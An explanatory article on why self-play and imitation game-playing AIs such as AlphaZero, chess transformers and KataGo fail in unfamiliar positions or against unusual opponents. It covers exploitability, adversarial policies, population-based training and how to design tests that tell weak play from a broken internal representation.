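# How game-playing AI fails outside its training, and how to tell weak play from a broken internal representation

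## What a learned game player is, and what can go wrong inside it

A learned game player is a program that gets its skill from training. Training adjusts the weights of a neural network, over millions of games against itself or millions of recorded moves, until the network's output leads to good play. Older chess programs evaluated positions using rules of thumb that experts wrote by hand. The best learned players are stronger than any human at chess and Go, but they can be surprisingly weak in some kinds of positions. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained a player of the board game Chomp that matched a perfect solver on every graded move of its own games but missed the right move in about one in six positions from random starts. The scores alone cannot explain the gap. The network may have encoded the random positions correctly and the program still chosen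 badly, or the encoding itself may have been wrong.

### Players that teach themselves and players that imitate

Most game programs have combined a search function, which looks ahead through possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which scores how good each position is. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had both functions. Learned players replace the handwritten evaluation with a neural network, and some drop the search altogether.

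One family of learned game players is modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its network, which takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and a single number, v, for the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that proposes moves is called the policy network and the part that estimates who is winning is called the value network, though in AlphaZero the two share most of their layers.

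The program does not simply play the move with the highest probability. It runs a tree search, a series of simulated lines of play that start from the current position. At each step of a line it picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(s,a) + C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move in position s, P is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N(s) is the total over all moves, and C is a constant that sets the balance between Q and the policy network's preference for less-tried moves. The search therefore tries a move if it has turned out well so far, or if the policy network gives it a high probability and the search has rarely tried it. When the simulations run out, the program plays the move it tried most often. The number of positions it examines before moving is called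 its number of visits.

Training is by self-play: the program generates its own games by playing against copies of itself, starting from random weights. Each finished game has a result z (−1, 0 or +1), and each position in it has a set of search proportions π, the share of the search that went to each move. The training procedure then changes the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖².

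The first term penalises errors in predicting the game's result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities p and those produced by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. The search usually picks better moves than the policy network alone, so training the network to match the search improves it, and the improved network then makes the next round of search better. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess this way, with 800 simulations per move and no outside information except the rules.

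An imitation player is trained on records of play to predict the move that was made, so how it plays depends heavily on whose moves it learns from. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took the positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess engine, rate every legal move in each position. Their largest network learned to predict those ratings, and it plays the legal move it rates highest. They also trained versions to predict the move Stockfish rated best directly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in the written scores of 16 million human games, without using an engine. The model's moves were legal 99.8% of the time.

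None of these imitation players searches, but a program can combine imitation with search. DeepChess, an earlier program that Silver and colleagues discuss, learned from human expert games to judge which of two positions was better, and used that judgement in an ordinary look-ahead search. General-purpose language models are also imitators, since whatever chess ability they have comes largely from text that people wrote.

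The two families overlap in the input they receive, and the input matters more for a diagnosis than the family does. AlphaZero gets the full board as a stack of grids that mark where each kind of piece stands, for the current position and the seven before it, with extra grids for information such as castling rights. The networks of Ruoss and colleagues also get the full board, as a line of text in a standard notation called FEN. Karvonen's model gets only the list of moves so far, which doesn't directly state where the pieces are.

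Programs also differ in whether they can break the rules. AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before it chooses, so its legal play is no evidence about what its network has learned. Karvonen's model has no such filter, so it can make illegal moves.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

A position, an opponent or an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when training never, or almost never, produced anything like it. A new position is not necessarily OOD, because new positions are common in chess. Karvonen checked 100 of his model's games and found that by the tenth turn all of them were no longer in the training set. A player therefore has to handle unseen positions to get through an ordinary middlegame.

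The cleanest example of positions outside a network's training data comes from Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025). In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, they deleted from the training data every position in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise in real games when pawns promote, but this network was never trained on them. Nobody outside the company can filter a commercial language model's training data, so Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used three kinds of position in decreasing order of likely familiarity: openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions after twenty random moves that are absent from that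 database, and boards with up to ten random pieces a side, besides the kings, on random squares. This ordering relies on a sensible guess about what the training data contained.

An opponent can be out-of-distribution while playing only legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested move-list networks against an opponent that chooses the legal move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. One network, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 97% of its games against this opponent, compared with 17% when the opponent played the moves the network rated most likely. Unusual opponents cause failures mostly by creating unusual positions, so the two categories overlap, but this opponent deliberately selects positions where the network is more likely to make an illegal move.

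The form of the input can shift as well. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, trained networks to output the exact position after each move in a list, then tested them on games of random legal moves. One of the larger networks got the position exactly right 98.7% of the time when the random games were no longer than human ones, but 61.2% of the time when they ran to their natural, greater length. Both tests used random moves under the same rules as in training, and the main difference was that the second test's move lists were longer than most in training.

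### Weak play and representation breakdown

A network encodes facts about a position in patterns of internal activity, called representations. Some of these facts come straight from the input. The network has to work out others, called derived features, such as whether a piece is pinned or whether a group of stones in Go is safe from capture.

Suppose a black knight stands between its own king and a white rook. The knight is pinned, meaning it may not move because that would expose the king, so White can take for free a pawn that the knight appears to guard. White, a learned player, leaves the pawn alone. Two different faults could produce this move, and the move alone doesn't show which one occurred. One is weak play, in which the network correctly encodes the facts that matter, including the pin, but the program still chooses a poor move. The other is representation breakdown, in which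 the network fails, on particular inputs, to encode facts on which the right move depends. In this case, its internal activity would mark the knight as free to recapture, and leaving the pawn would be a reasonable response to that error.

What can break depends on the input. A player that receives the board cannot lose the board, since a fresh and correct copy arrives at every move and no error can build up over the game. It can still miscompute a derived feature. Pleiss and colleagues gave each language model the full position in text, and the rate of illegal moves still rose sharply as the positions became less familiar, though the rules are the same everywhere. Those models had no game to lose track of, so they must have gone wrong in working out, from a position in plain view, what the rules allowed. (A language model does have to unpack a line of text into squares, and may slip there.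 AlphaZero's input is already a grid.)

A move-list player can fail before it judges a position, because it first has to rebuild the board from the moves. If it misplaces a bishop at move 12, every later judgement may rest on a wrong board. Walker and Lyons measured how often networks trained only to rebuild the board make such errors. Their largest networks got every detail right in at least 99.95% of positions from human games, but in only 96.6% to 99.0% of positions from random games of the same length. The error rate therefore rose from at most one position in 2,000 to between one in 100 and about one in 30. A wrongly rebuilt board is thus a plausible cause when a move-list player blunders in a strange position, but not when AlphaZero does.

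Search can correct some of the network's errors. AlphaZero's search applies the exact rules, so in the example of the pinned knight it would find within two moves that no recapture exists, whatever the network had encoded. Silver and colleagues add that the search averages many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. But if the value network misjudges a whole class of positions in the same way, and the refutation lies deeper than the search reaches, averaging will preserve the mistake. This is more than a theoretical worry, because otherwise weak opponents have beaten superhuman Go programs.

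In training-time collapse, a network's features lose variety during training, which affects all inputs. Despite the confusingly similar name, this is a different fault from representation breakdown, which can occur in a network that still plays flawlessly on familiar positions. Collapse should harm play on those positions too.

### Two other explanations

A bad move in a strange position need not come from either fault. A model trained to imitate players may be imitating a weak one. Karvonen's larger model won 69.6% of its games against Stockfish's lowest setting from the normal starting position, but only 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that a game with such an opening looks like a game between beginners, and the best prediction of a beginner's next move is a bad move. If so, the random opening didn't confuse the model, which did what its training rewarded.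 This explanation doesn't apply to a model trained purely by self-play, because it has no human games to copy.

The player may also be playing well but pursuing the wrong goal. In Horde, a chess variant that Mészáros and colleagues used as a test, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. A network trained on ordinary chess has learned to checkmate a king, so as Black it could encode every pawn correctly and still pursue a king that White does not have. The evaluation can also measure a different goal from the one the player was trained on. The Connect Four solver that Kong and colleagues used scores quick wins above slow ones, whereas AlphaZero's training rewards every win equally, with +1. Grading strictly by the solver's score will therefore count some sound but slower wins as errors.

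### Ratings, win rates and search

Reports of playing strength mostly use Elo ratings, which turn game results into one number per player. On the usual scale, player a's expected score against player b, with a draw counted as half a win, is

1 / (1 + 10^((e(b) − e(a))/400)),

where e is the rating. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Only differences enter the formula, so a rating means little apart from the pool of opponents behind it. The largest network of Ruoss and colleagues had a Lichess rating of 2299 against other programs and 2895 against humans.

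A win rate is an even cruder measure because it depends on the opponent, who may not punish mistakes. Kong and colleagues therefore distinguish superhuman play (beating strong opponents) from perfect play (choosing a best move in every legal position). Most of the famous results in this field concern superhuman play.

Any strength rating should state the amount of search used. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, AlphaZero's policy network alone rated 1777 and its value network alone 1992. With 400 simulations per move, the same program reached 2470, which under the Elo formula gives it an expected score of about 98% against the policy network alone. Blunders by a network alone are therefore different evidence from blunders after a long search, and the two should not be pooled.

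Diagnosis starts with a test that changes one thing at a time and scores the player's moves against a known correct answer. The next step is to check whether the player still obeys the rules and treats equivalent positions alike, which can reveal a faulty representation of the board without examining the network's internal activity. The last step is to read which facts that activity encodes, then alter them and see whether the moves change as expected from weak play or from a broken representation.

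## Why self-play leaves a player unprepared for new opponents and positions

A self-play program learns from games against itself, so its current way of playing determines which positions it trains on. Training corrects errors only in those positions. Over millions of games, the program becomes very strong in the kinds of positions it keeps reaching, but it can still make large errors in others.

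### How errors survive training

Let d(s) be the share of training positions that are of type s when the current player takes both sides. Training reduces the average loss

L(θ) = Σ d(s) · ℓ(θ, s),

where ℓ(θ, s) is the network's average error on positions of type s. If d(s) is zero, that type drops out of the sum, however bad the error is. This is often harmless, because what a network learns from familiar positions usually carries over to new ones. Where it doesn't carry over, nothing in training will reveal the mistake.

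A network may give a good move too low a probability and also undervalue the positions that follow it. The search tries the move a few times, gets poor values and turns to other moves, so the program almost never plays it. The policy network is then trained to match how often the search tried each move, which lowers this move's probability further. The opponent is a copy with the same wrong estimate, so it can't expose the mistake. Both sides avoid the positions whose results would contradict the estimate, and the error can persist however many more games they play.

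Training can put very little pressure on the network to fix such an error, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a type of position comes up once in 100,000 self-play games, and each game contributes 100 positions to training, so that one training position in 10 million is of this type. Suppose also that the network makes the largest possible error there, predicting a certain win (v = +1) when the game is lost (z = −1). The squared error is 4, which adds only 0.0000004 to the average loss. If a familiar type of position comes up ten times in every game, reducing its squared error by just 0.001 lowers the average loss by 0.0001, which is 250 times as much as eliminating the rare error would. The rare error also hardly affects the player's rating, since it loses only one game in 100,000, but an opponent who can steer play into that position will win every game.

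Designers of self-play programs know that training needs to cover varied positions. Plaat credits the stable learning of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, partly to its very large number of games and to the variety that tree search adds. AlphaZero also randomises its play by adding noise to the policy network's probabilities at the start of each search. Early in the game, it picks moves in proportion to how often the search visited them, instead of always taking the most visited one. This works well for single unusual moves, but reaching a strange position may take several in a row. If each of five such moves has a 1% chance of being played, the whole sequence occurs on average once in 10 billion games, over 200 times as many as AlphaZero played in its chess training.

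The random choice of moves also stops early. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, counted the distinct positions that AlphaZero visited at each depth of Connect Four. Their version picked its first ten moves at random in this way, and the curve of distinct positions bent sharply at move ten. More randomness would widen the coverage, but it would also weaken the play, and the value network would learn from the results of those weaker games.

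Shared errors can also put false results into the training data. Kong and colleagues used their solver to identify 814 positions from 60 Connect Four self-play games where the side to move was losing. That side went on to win from 117 of them (14.4%) because the opposing copy failed to exploit its advantage. In training, a game like that labels a lost position as a win. The exact rate is uncertain because many of these positions came from the same games, but the result shows why playing more games of the same kind may not help.

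The most direct test of the coverage argument comes from *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), which collected 53 puzzles that confuse chess engines. Many are fortresses, in which the side with far fewer pieces can hold a draw indefinitely. The paper's retrained AlphaZero solved 3.64% of the puzzles with a million simulations per position. When it also trained on self-play games that started from the puzzle positions, without being given the solutions, it solved 96.23%. The same kind of network, trained by the same method, could evidently learn these positions once they occurred in its games.

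That figure alone could reflect memorisation, so Zahavy and colleagues also split the puzzles at random, trained on one part and tested on the other. The solve rate was 88.24%. When they trained on one well-known fortress position and tested on another, it was only 11.76%. Learning transferred between similar puzzles but mostly did not transfer to one that differed more. People had composed these puzzles to trick computers, so the 3.64% figure does not estimate how often AlphaZero fails in odd positions generally. The experiment also does not distinguish weak play from a broken representation, since new training data could have repaired either. In the positions that Zahavy and colleagues examined closely, the network's value estimates improved even before any search, which at least shows that the repair was in the network.

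Better play can further narrow the range of positions a player sees in training. The Chomp player that was perfect in its own games but not from random starts had received extra training signals from a solver. Kong and colleagues suggest that it made mistakes on the random positions because perfect play may never reach them. This explanation is plausible but not established, since they graded only 35 such positions.

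### Exploitability, and why beating past versions is not enough

Game theorists measure a player's worst case by its exploitability, which is how much it loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent that suits it worst. For a player π,

e(π) = v* − min u(π, σ),

where u(π, σ) is π's average result against opponent σ, the minimum runs over every possible opponent, and v* is the result that perfect play guarantees. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

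A player's exploitability can be much larger than its losses in an ordinary match suggest. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and a stake of 1 each, a first player who plays perfectly loses 1/18 of a unit per hand on average. In *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Kujur (2026) removed the first player's ability to bet, so that it had to check and then fold to any bet. An opponent who always bets wins this player's stake every hand, so the player's exploitability, meaning its worst-case loss beyond that of perfect play, is 1 − 1/18, or about 0.94. The player lost about 0.93 per hand against an opponent that kept learning, but only about 0.23 against a fixed opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. A perfect opponent never loses on average, but it doesn't adapt to exploit weaknesses. Results against any one opponent, even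 a perfect one, therefore give only a lower bound on exploitability.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why a player's record against its own past versions doesn't bound its exploitability either. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, v* is 0. When the current player always chooses rock, training against a copy of it produces a player that always chooses paper. Repeating the process produces one that always chooses scissors, then one that always chooses rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, but each has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible. Even a player that beats all its past versions can be this exploitable. If every earlier version chose rock, a player that always chooses paper beats them all but loses every game to scissors. Relations where A beats B and B beats C but C beats A are called non-transitive. Where they occur, a player can keep beating its previous versions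 without becoming less exploitable.

In fictitious play, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in finite two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the average settles at one third for each move, which has zero exploitability, but the move chosen in any single round is still fully exploitable.

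A more general result uses regret, the amount by which the best single strategy in hindsight would have outscored a player's actual play. Suppose each player's regret, averaged over all rounds, is at most ε, and the first player's average result is ū. No fixed strategy would have earned the first player more than ū + ε against the opponent's averaged strategy, so v* is at most ū + ε. Likewise, no opponent can hold the first player's averaged strategy below ū − ε. The exploitability of that averaged strategy is therefore at most 2ε.

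Plain self-play with a network doesn't meet these conditions. The guarantee covers the averaged strategy, but a self-play program normally plays with its latest weights. The guarantee also requires low regret against every alternative, including lines of play that never came up, while the network gets only approximate corrections on the positions it visited. In chess and Go, unlike rock-paper-scissors, both players see everything, so a perfect player doesn't need to randomise. But imperfect players of these games can still form cycles. Superhuman Go programs beat human players but lose to certain trained opponents. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that novices can easily learn to defend against those opponents' main trick.

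### A collapse that the self-play score concealed

Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, recorded a player losing its general ability while its self-play results looked normal. In the game, two agents move around a 10 × 10 grid and claim the tiles they step on. An agent can also lock the tile it occupies so the opponent can't take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents trained at the same time, with separate networks and no search. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

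An early version won only 26.8% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and Singh traced this to five errors in the set-up, such as a reward for locked tiles that grew far too large. After Singh fixed these, the agent won 73.5% of its games against the random opponent after 8,000 training games, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Two random players split their games evenly, so the extra training had made the agent much worse than random. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout.

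Singh's explanation is that each agent kept adjusting to the other's current habits until both had specialised in one opponent. Because they adapted equally fast, the score between them stayed level. A level score is nearly useless as a measure of quality, since two beginners or two perfect players would also split their games. A lopsided score can also mislead. When Singh trained a version without rescaling its inputs to a common range, the agent won 97% to 100% of its recent games against its partner by game 8,400, but later won 12.6% of its games against the random opponent.

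Singh also says the collapsed pair had reached a Nash equilibrium, which can't be right if the game is only about winning. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy never loses on average to any opponent, including one that plays random moves. The agents were also rewarded for claiming and locking tiles, so they may have reached an equilibrium of a different game, and the failure would then be partly a case of pursuing the wrong goal. But a later version, rewarded only for claiming and locking tiles and not for winning, won 87.1% of its games against the random opponent, which counts against that explanation.

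The remedy was to replace the training partner with the random player in 20% of games. Over ten training runs, the average win rate against the random opponent after 12,000 games was 77.1%, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. This change requires almost no extra work, but because the random player now appeared in both training and test, the result shows only that the agents stayed prepared for an opponent they kept meeting, not that they could handle a new one. The collapse was seen in a single run, in one game and with one learning method, so how often it happens is unknown. Even one run is enough to show, however, that testing against a fixed outside opponent can reveal a failure that the self-play score misses.

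Tseng and colleagues suspect a related cause in Go. They replaced the usual kind of network with a vision transformer, and the resulting program had the same weakness to encircling attacks. This apparently ruled out the network design, so they name training against an identical opponent as a likely remaining cause, though they did not test it directly.

### When the partner changes

Self-play can fail even in cooperative games, where the other player is trying to help. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever without communicating. If they pick the same one, they score its value, and otherwise they score nothing. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. A pair trained together settles on one of the 1-point levers and scores 1. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers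 from each other, so a separately trained pair may settle on a different one. Strangers who each choose among the nine at random match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can single out.

Their method, other-play, builds this reasoning into training. Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the highest joint score J(π¹, π²). Other-play maximises

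E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ],

where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the identical levers, and E is the average over all such relabellings. A convention that depends on an arbitrary label no longer earns anything, because the partner may have the labels in another order.

Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints to help the team play cards in the right order. Self-play agents reach superhuman scores with their training partners, partly through private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card", which a new partner would take to be about colour. In Hanabi, other-play swaps the colours for one player during training, which makes such codes useless.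 Agents trained this way scored higher with independently trained partners than self-play agents did, and also did better with humans in preliminary tests.

Other-play requires advance knowledge of which features of the game are interchangeable, and it leaves other conventions in place. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play had previously held the best score with unfamiliar partners, and that its agents tended to use a rank hint to mean that a card was playable. Ranks, unlike colours, are not interchangeable, so shuffling colours doesn't remove that habit. A partner who uses colour hints for the same purpose could still misunderstand. In that case, an agent may represent the cards correctly and be wrong only about what its partner meant.

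### Training against more opponents

An obvious response is to train against many opponents instead of one. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by keeping a collection of players. It measures how they perform against one another, finds the equilibrium mixture from the results, and trains a new player to beat that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it adds paper and then scissors, after which the equilibrium mixture is one third of each and nothing can exploit it. In a large game, every addition needs another training run and a new set of matches, and the mixture is safe from exploitation only if the training method can find the strategies that would beat it.

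The evidence for PSRO here is weak. Zahavy and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in chess and found that more elaborate methods did not substantially outperform plain self-play or PSRO, perhaps because chess between strong players is largely transitive. However, they judged the methods by strength and puzzle-solving, which may not reveal a rare weakness.

Kujur tried PSRO on the poker player that could not bet. With a population of five, the player's loss fell from about 0.93 per hand to 0.42. Because the player had no choices left to improve, the drop can only mean that its opponents exploited it less thoroughly. Kujur also claims that larger populations help steadily, but the reported loss rises with population size, from 0.28 for a population of three to 0.60 for fifteen.

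AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained in a league. Its main players trained against current and past members of the league, while other players, called exploiters, trained to find their weaknesses. In 2019 AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked human players. To reach that level, twelve players started from human games and then trained in parallel for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips. Even so, a league protects only against weaknesses the exploiters find. Singh notes that players trained against a fixed pool can lose to strategies outside it.

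DeepNash, which DeepMind built in 2022 for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, instead changes the learning rule. Training penalises the player for moving away from a reference strategy, which stops it from cycling through strategies as in rock-paper-scissors. Once the player's strategy settles, it becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In the exact version of the method, the successive strategies approach an equilibrium. After billions of games of self-play, DeepNash won 84% of its games against expert humans on an online Stratego site. The theory gives a reason to expect robustness, and the human games are good evidence of strength, but nobody has measured the worst case because Stratego is far too large for anyone to compute the program's exploitability.

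### Starting from other positions

While these methods change the player's opponents, Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit changes the positions its games start from. It stores positions from earlier games or from the search, and starts many self-play games from one chosen at random. At the end of training, its variants scored 59% to 64% against standard AlphaZero in Connect Four, and 64% to 67% in Go on a 9 × 9 board. Their value networks were also more accurate. In 9 × 9 Go, their average squared error on positions from normal games was between 0.214 and 0.241, compared with 0.293 for AlphaZero.

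It isn't clear how much of this comes from better coverage. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so Go-Exploit completed about twice as many for the same amount of training data, which gave the value network about twice as many independent results to learn from. The comparison also held the number of learning steps fixed without accounting for the additional complete games that some variants play to fill their store of positions from the search.

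The advantage also fades. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, found that Go-Exploit led AlphaZero early in training, but by the end it had fallen behind in 9 × 9 Go and in Hex, a game of connecting opposite sides of a board. Their explanation is that a well-trained player has already mastered most stored positions, so picking among them at random wastes effort. Their own method prefers positions with high regret, which they define as

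R(s_t) = (1/(T − t)) · Σ (V(s_i) − z)²,

where the sum runs over the positions from s_t to the end of the game at time T, V is the search's value for the chosen move and z is the result. (This differs from the game-theoretic regret above.) Across 9 × 9 Go, Othello and Hex it finished on average 77 Elo points above AlphaZero and 89 above Go-Exploit, at about 150 hours of graphics-processor time per training run. Starting from an already strong 9 × 9 Go player, it raised the win rate against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, from 69.3% to 78.2%, while AlphaZero and Go-Exploit made no real progress with the same additional training.

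Regret only identifies positions where the player's prediction disagreed with the result. If both copies evaluate a lost position as won, and the side that should lose wins, the prediction matches the result and the regret is close to zero. The measure could therefore miss the false wins that Kong and colleagues counted in Connect Four whenever the player had predicted them.

Zahavy and colleagues built variety into the player itself by training a team of ten chess players that share one network, with an extra input identifying the player. Nine get a bonus for reaching piece placements that differ from those of their nearest teammate, and the tenth is rewarded only for results. The team developed different openings and pawn structures, and it solved more of the hard puzzles than AlphaZero. The best single player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero. The team, using search results to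 choose a player for each position, was 50 points stronger, which means an expected score of about 57%.

The team played no more training games than AlphaZero did, and training took about a week. It needs more computation during play, however, because every member has to search a position before the program can choose among their moves. If all ten members misjudge a position, no rule for choosing among their moves will produce the right move.

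## Designing a test that changes one thing at a time

A self-play program makes its worst errors in positions that did not come up in its training, so a test has to put it in such positions on purpose. But an unusual position usually differs from a familiar one in several ways. It may be more lopsided, offer more good moves or come later in the game, and any of these can lower a player's score even if the network handles unfamiliar positions well. A useful test changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and starts from positions where the player hardly ever fails.

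### Start from a ceiling

On a 10 × 11 Chomp board, the plain AlphaZero of Kong and colleagues found a winning move on 47% of graded turns in its own games, and in 14 of 35 positions (40%) from random starts. We can't conclude from this that unfamiliar positions made it play worse, because it had not learned to play the familiar ones. The version with extra training signals from a solver made no errors on 793 graded turns in its own games, so its errors from random starts need an explanation.

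A network can be at ceiling on one measure but not on another. The chess network of Mészáros and colleagues chose a legal move in all 1,000 held-out ordinary positions, so its true rate of illegal moves in such positions is below about 0.4%. A higher rate in strange positions would show that something has changed. But the network matched Stockfish's first choice in only 56% of the same ordinary positions. Its move quality is not at ceiling, so a tester can only compare how far the score drops.

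Easy positions also help to check the test itself. On square Chomp boards, Kong and colleagues found that plain AlphaZero chose the solver's move on every winning turn of the games they recorded, so their move encoding, solver and logging evidently worked. The result is weaker evidence that AlphaZero plays Chomp well, because square boards have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, then copies each of the opponent's bites from one line on the other. The recorded games follow exactly this pattern, which doesn't work on boards that aren't square.

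### Stranger positions, step by step

The position is the easiest thing to change, and the changes can go up in steps.

| Kind of position | Example from chess | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen but ordinary | Positions from games held out of training | Very little, so these set the ceiling |
| After random opening moves | 20 random legal moves, then normal play | The balance between the sides; how skilled the players appear |
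| Filtered out of training | Three queens on one side | The stage of the game, since promotions come late |
| Shuffled starting position | The back-rank pieces in another order | The number of reasonable moves |
| Impossible material | 15 knights and 4 rooks against a lone king | Nearly everything, including how many moves win |

The last row comes from a set that Mészáros and colleagues built to find the limits of their network. A side can have at most ten knights, its original two plus eight promoted pawns, so no game could produce 15. These boards are useful for checking whether the network's moves are legal, but White is so far ahead that many moves win, which makes the boards a poor test of move quality.

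Random openings are easy to generate, and the tester can lengthen them gradually to see whether the score falls with each addition. But they don't guarantee that a position is new, and some training sets include random play. Karvonen made a small share of one training set games between Stockfish and a player that moves at random, hoping to make the model more robust.

Filtering the training data guarantees that the network never trains on the kind of position used to test it. The designer picks a property that software can check, such as a side having three queens, deletes every training position with that property, trains a new network on the rest, and then tests it on positions that have the property. Mészáros and colleagues deleted about 2.5 million of 528 million positions, few enough to leave training otherwise almost unchanged. The filter has to remove every position with the property,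 because deleting only the test positions would leave near copies from the same games.

The test positions are guaranteed to be new to the network, but they may not be difficult. Each of three queens moves just as a single queen does, so a network that has learned how one queen moves may cope without learning anything more. The guarantee also applies only to a network that the designer trains from scratch. Filtering is harder with self-play because there is no fixed data set. A designer could discard positions with the property before each round of training, but the search would still pass through them, which would influence what the network learns about neighbouring positions.

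### Changing the rules or the input

Changing a game's rules can change the right move as well as the position, which makes the result hard to interpret. It helps to change something that varies by degree, such as komi, the fixed number of points White receives in Go as compensation for moving second. KataGo takes the komi as an input, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that KataGo's training drew it at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. A komi of 6.5 is therefore ordinary and a komi of 12 is five standard deviations above the mean, but the board and the goal are the same in both cases.

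Changing the input means describing the same position in another way. For a player that reads a list of moves, the tester can reach the same chess position through a different order of moves. For a player that reads FEN, the tester can change the move number at the end of the line. Neither change affects which move is best, so if the player switches to a worse move, the change in description caused it.

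When a program's input includes recent moves, a tester can easily change the history along with the board. Wang and colleagues discuss a test in which Lan and colleagues (2022) added two moves to a Go board, which made KataGo play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits. The added moves barely changed the winning chances that KataGo estimated with 800 visits, a sensible check that the position itself had not become much better or worse. But in the altered history, KataGo had just chosen a seemingly poor move, so we cannot tell from the test whether the board or this implausible history caused the blunder. A tester can avoid the problem by reaching the position through a whole game of plausible moves.

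### Training an opponent to find the weakness

If a weakness shows up once in 100,000 ordinary games, a tester who samples positions at random will probably miss it. An adversarial policy, an opponent trained only to beat one fixed player, can learn to find it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that a fixed player is part of its opponent's environment, like the rules, so the opponent faces an ordinary single-player learning problem.

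Wang and colleagues call their adaptation of AlphaZero's training victim-play. They freeze the victim's weights, start the adversary with random weights, and have the two play each other repeatedly. The adversary trains only on positions from its own turns, so that it learns to exploit the victim rather than imitate it.

The search also has to change, because AlphaZero's search uses the program's own policy network for both sides. That is correct in self-play, but an adversary searching this way would plan against a copy of itself. In adversarial tree search, the adversary still uses AlphaZero's formula and its own network to pick its own moves. On the victim's turns, it runs the victim's policy network on the position and samples a reply from the resulting probabilities. The averages and counts in the formula exclude positions where the victim is to move, unless the game ends there.

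Drawing the victim's replies from its policy network ignores the victim's search. A recursive version instead runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns. This predicts a searching victim far better, but it multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues trained with the policy-network version.

An adversary with random weights loses almost every game against a strong program, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore used a curriculum. In their longer training run, the adversary first faced an early, weak version of KataGo playing without search, and moved on to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they raised that version's visits in stages up to 131,072.

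To do this, a tester needs a victim that stays fixed and must be able to run its network on any position and see the output, but doesn't need the weights. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of the program has it. Their curriculum also relied on earlier versions of KataGo, which are public. The maker of a closed product may not release its earlier versions.

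Like any single opponent, a successful adversary σ′ gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability:

e(π) ≥ v* − u(π, σ′).

Nobody knows v* for full-size Go, but if each player takes Black in half the games, any advantage to Black cancels and v* averages to zero. Suppose an adversary wins 90% of such games. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the victim averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so its exploitability is at least 0.8 out of a possible 1.

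The bound may be loose. Timbers and colleagues tested their method on games where the exact exploitability is known. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, their neural-network adversaries found 86% to 97% of it. Against a player that always calls in a larger form of poker, they found only 69%.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety. In chess, the method trained an adversary that could beat AlphaZero after 50,000 training steps, but not after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues suspect that the adversary never won against the stronger versions and so had no wins to learn from. Those versions may have been just as exploitable in principle.

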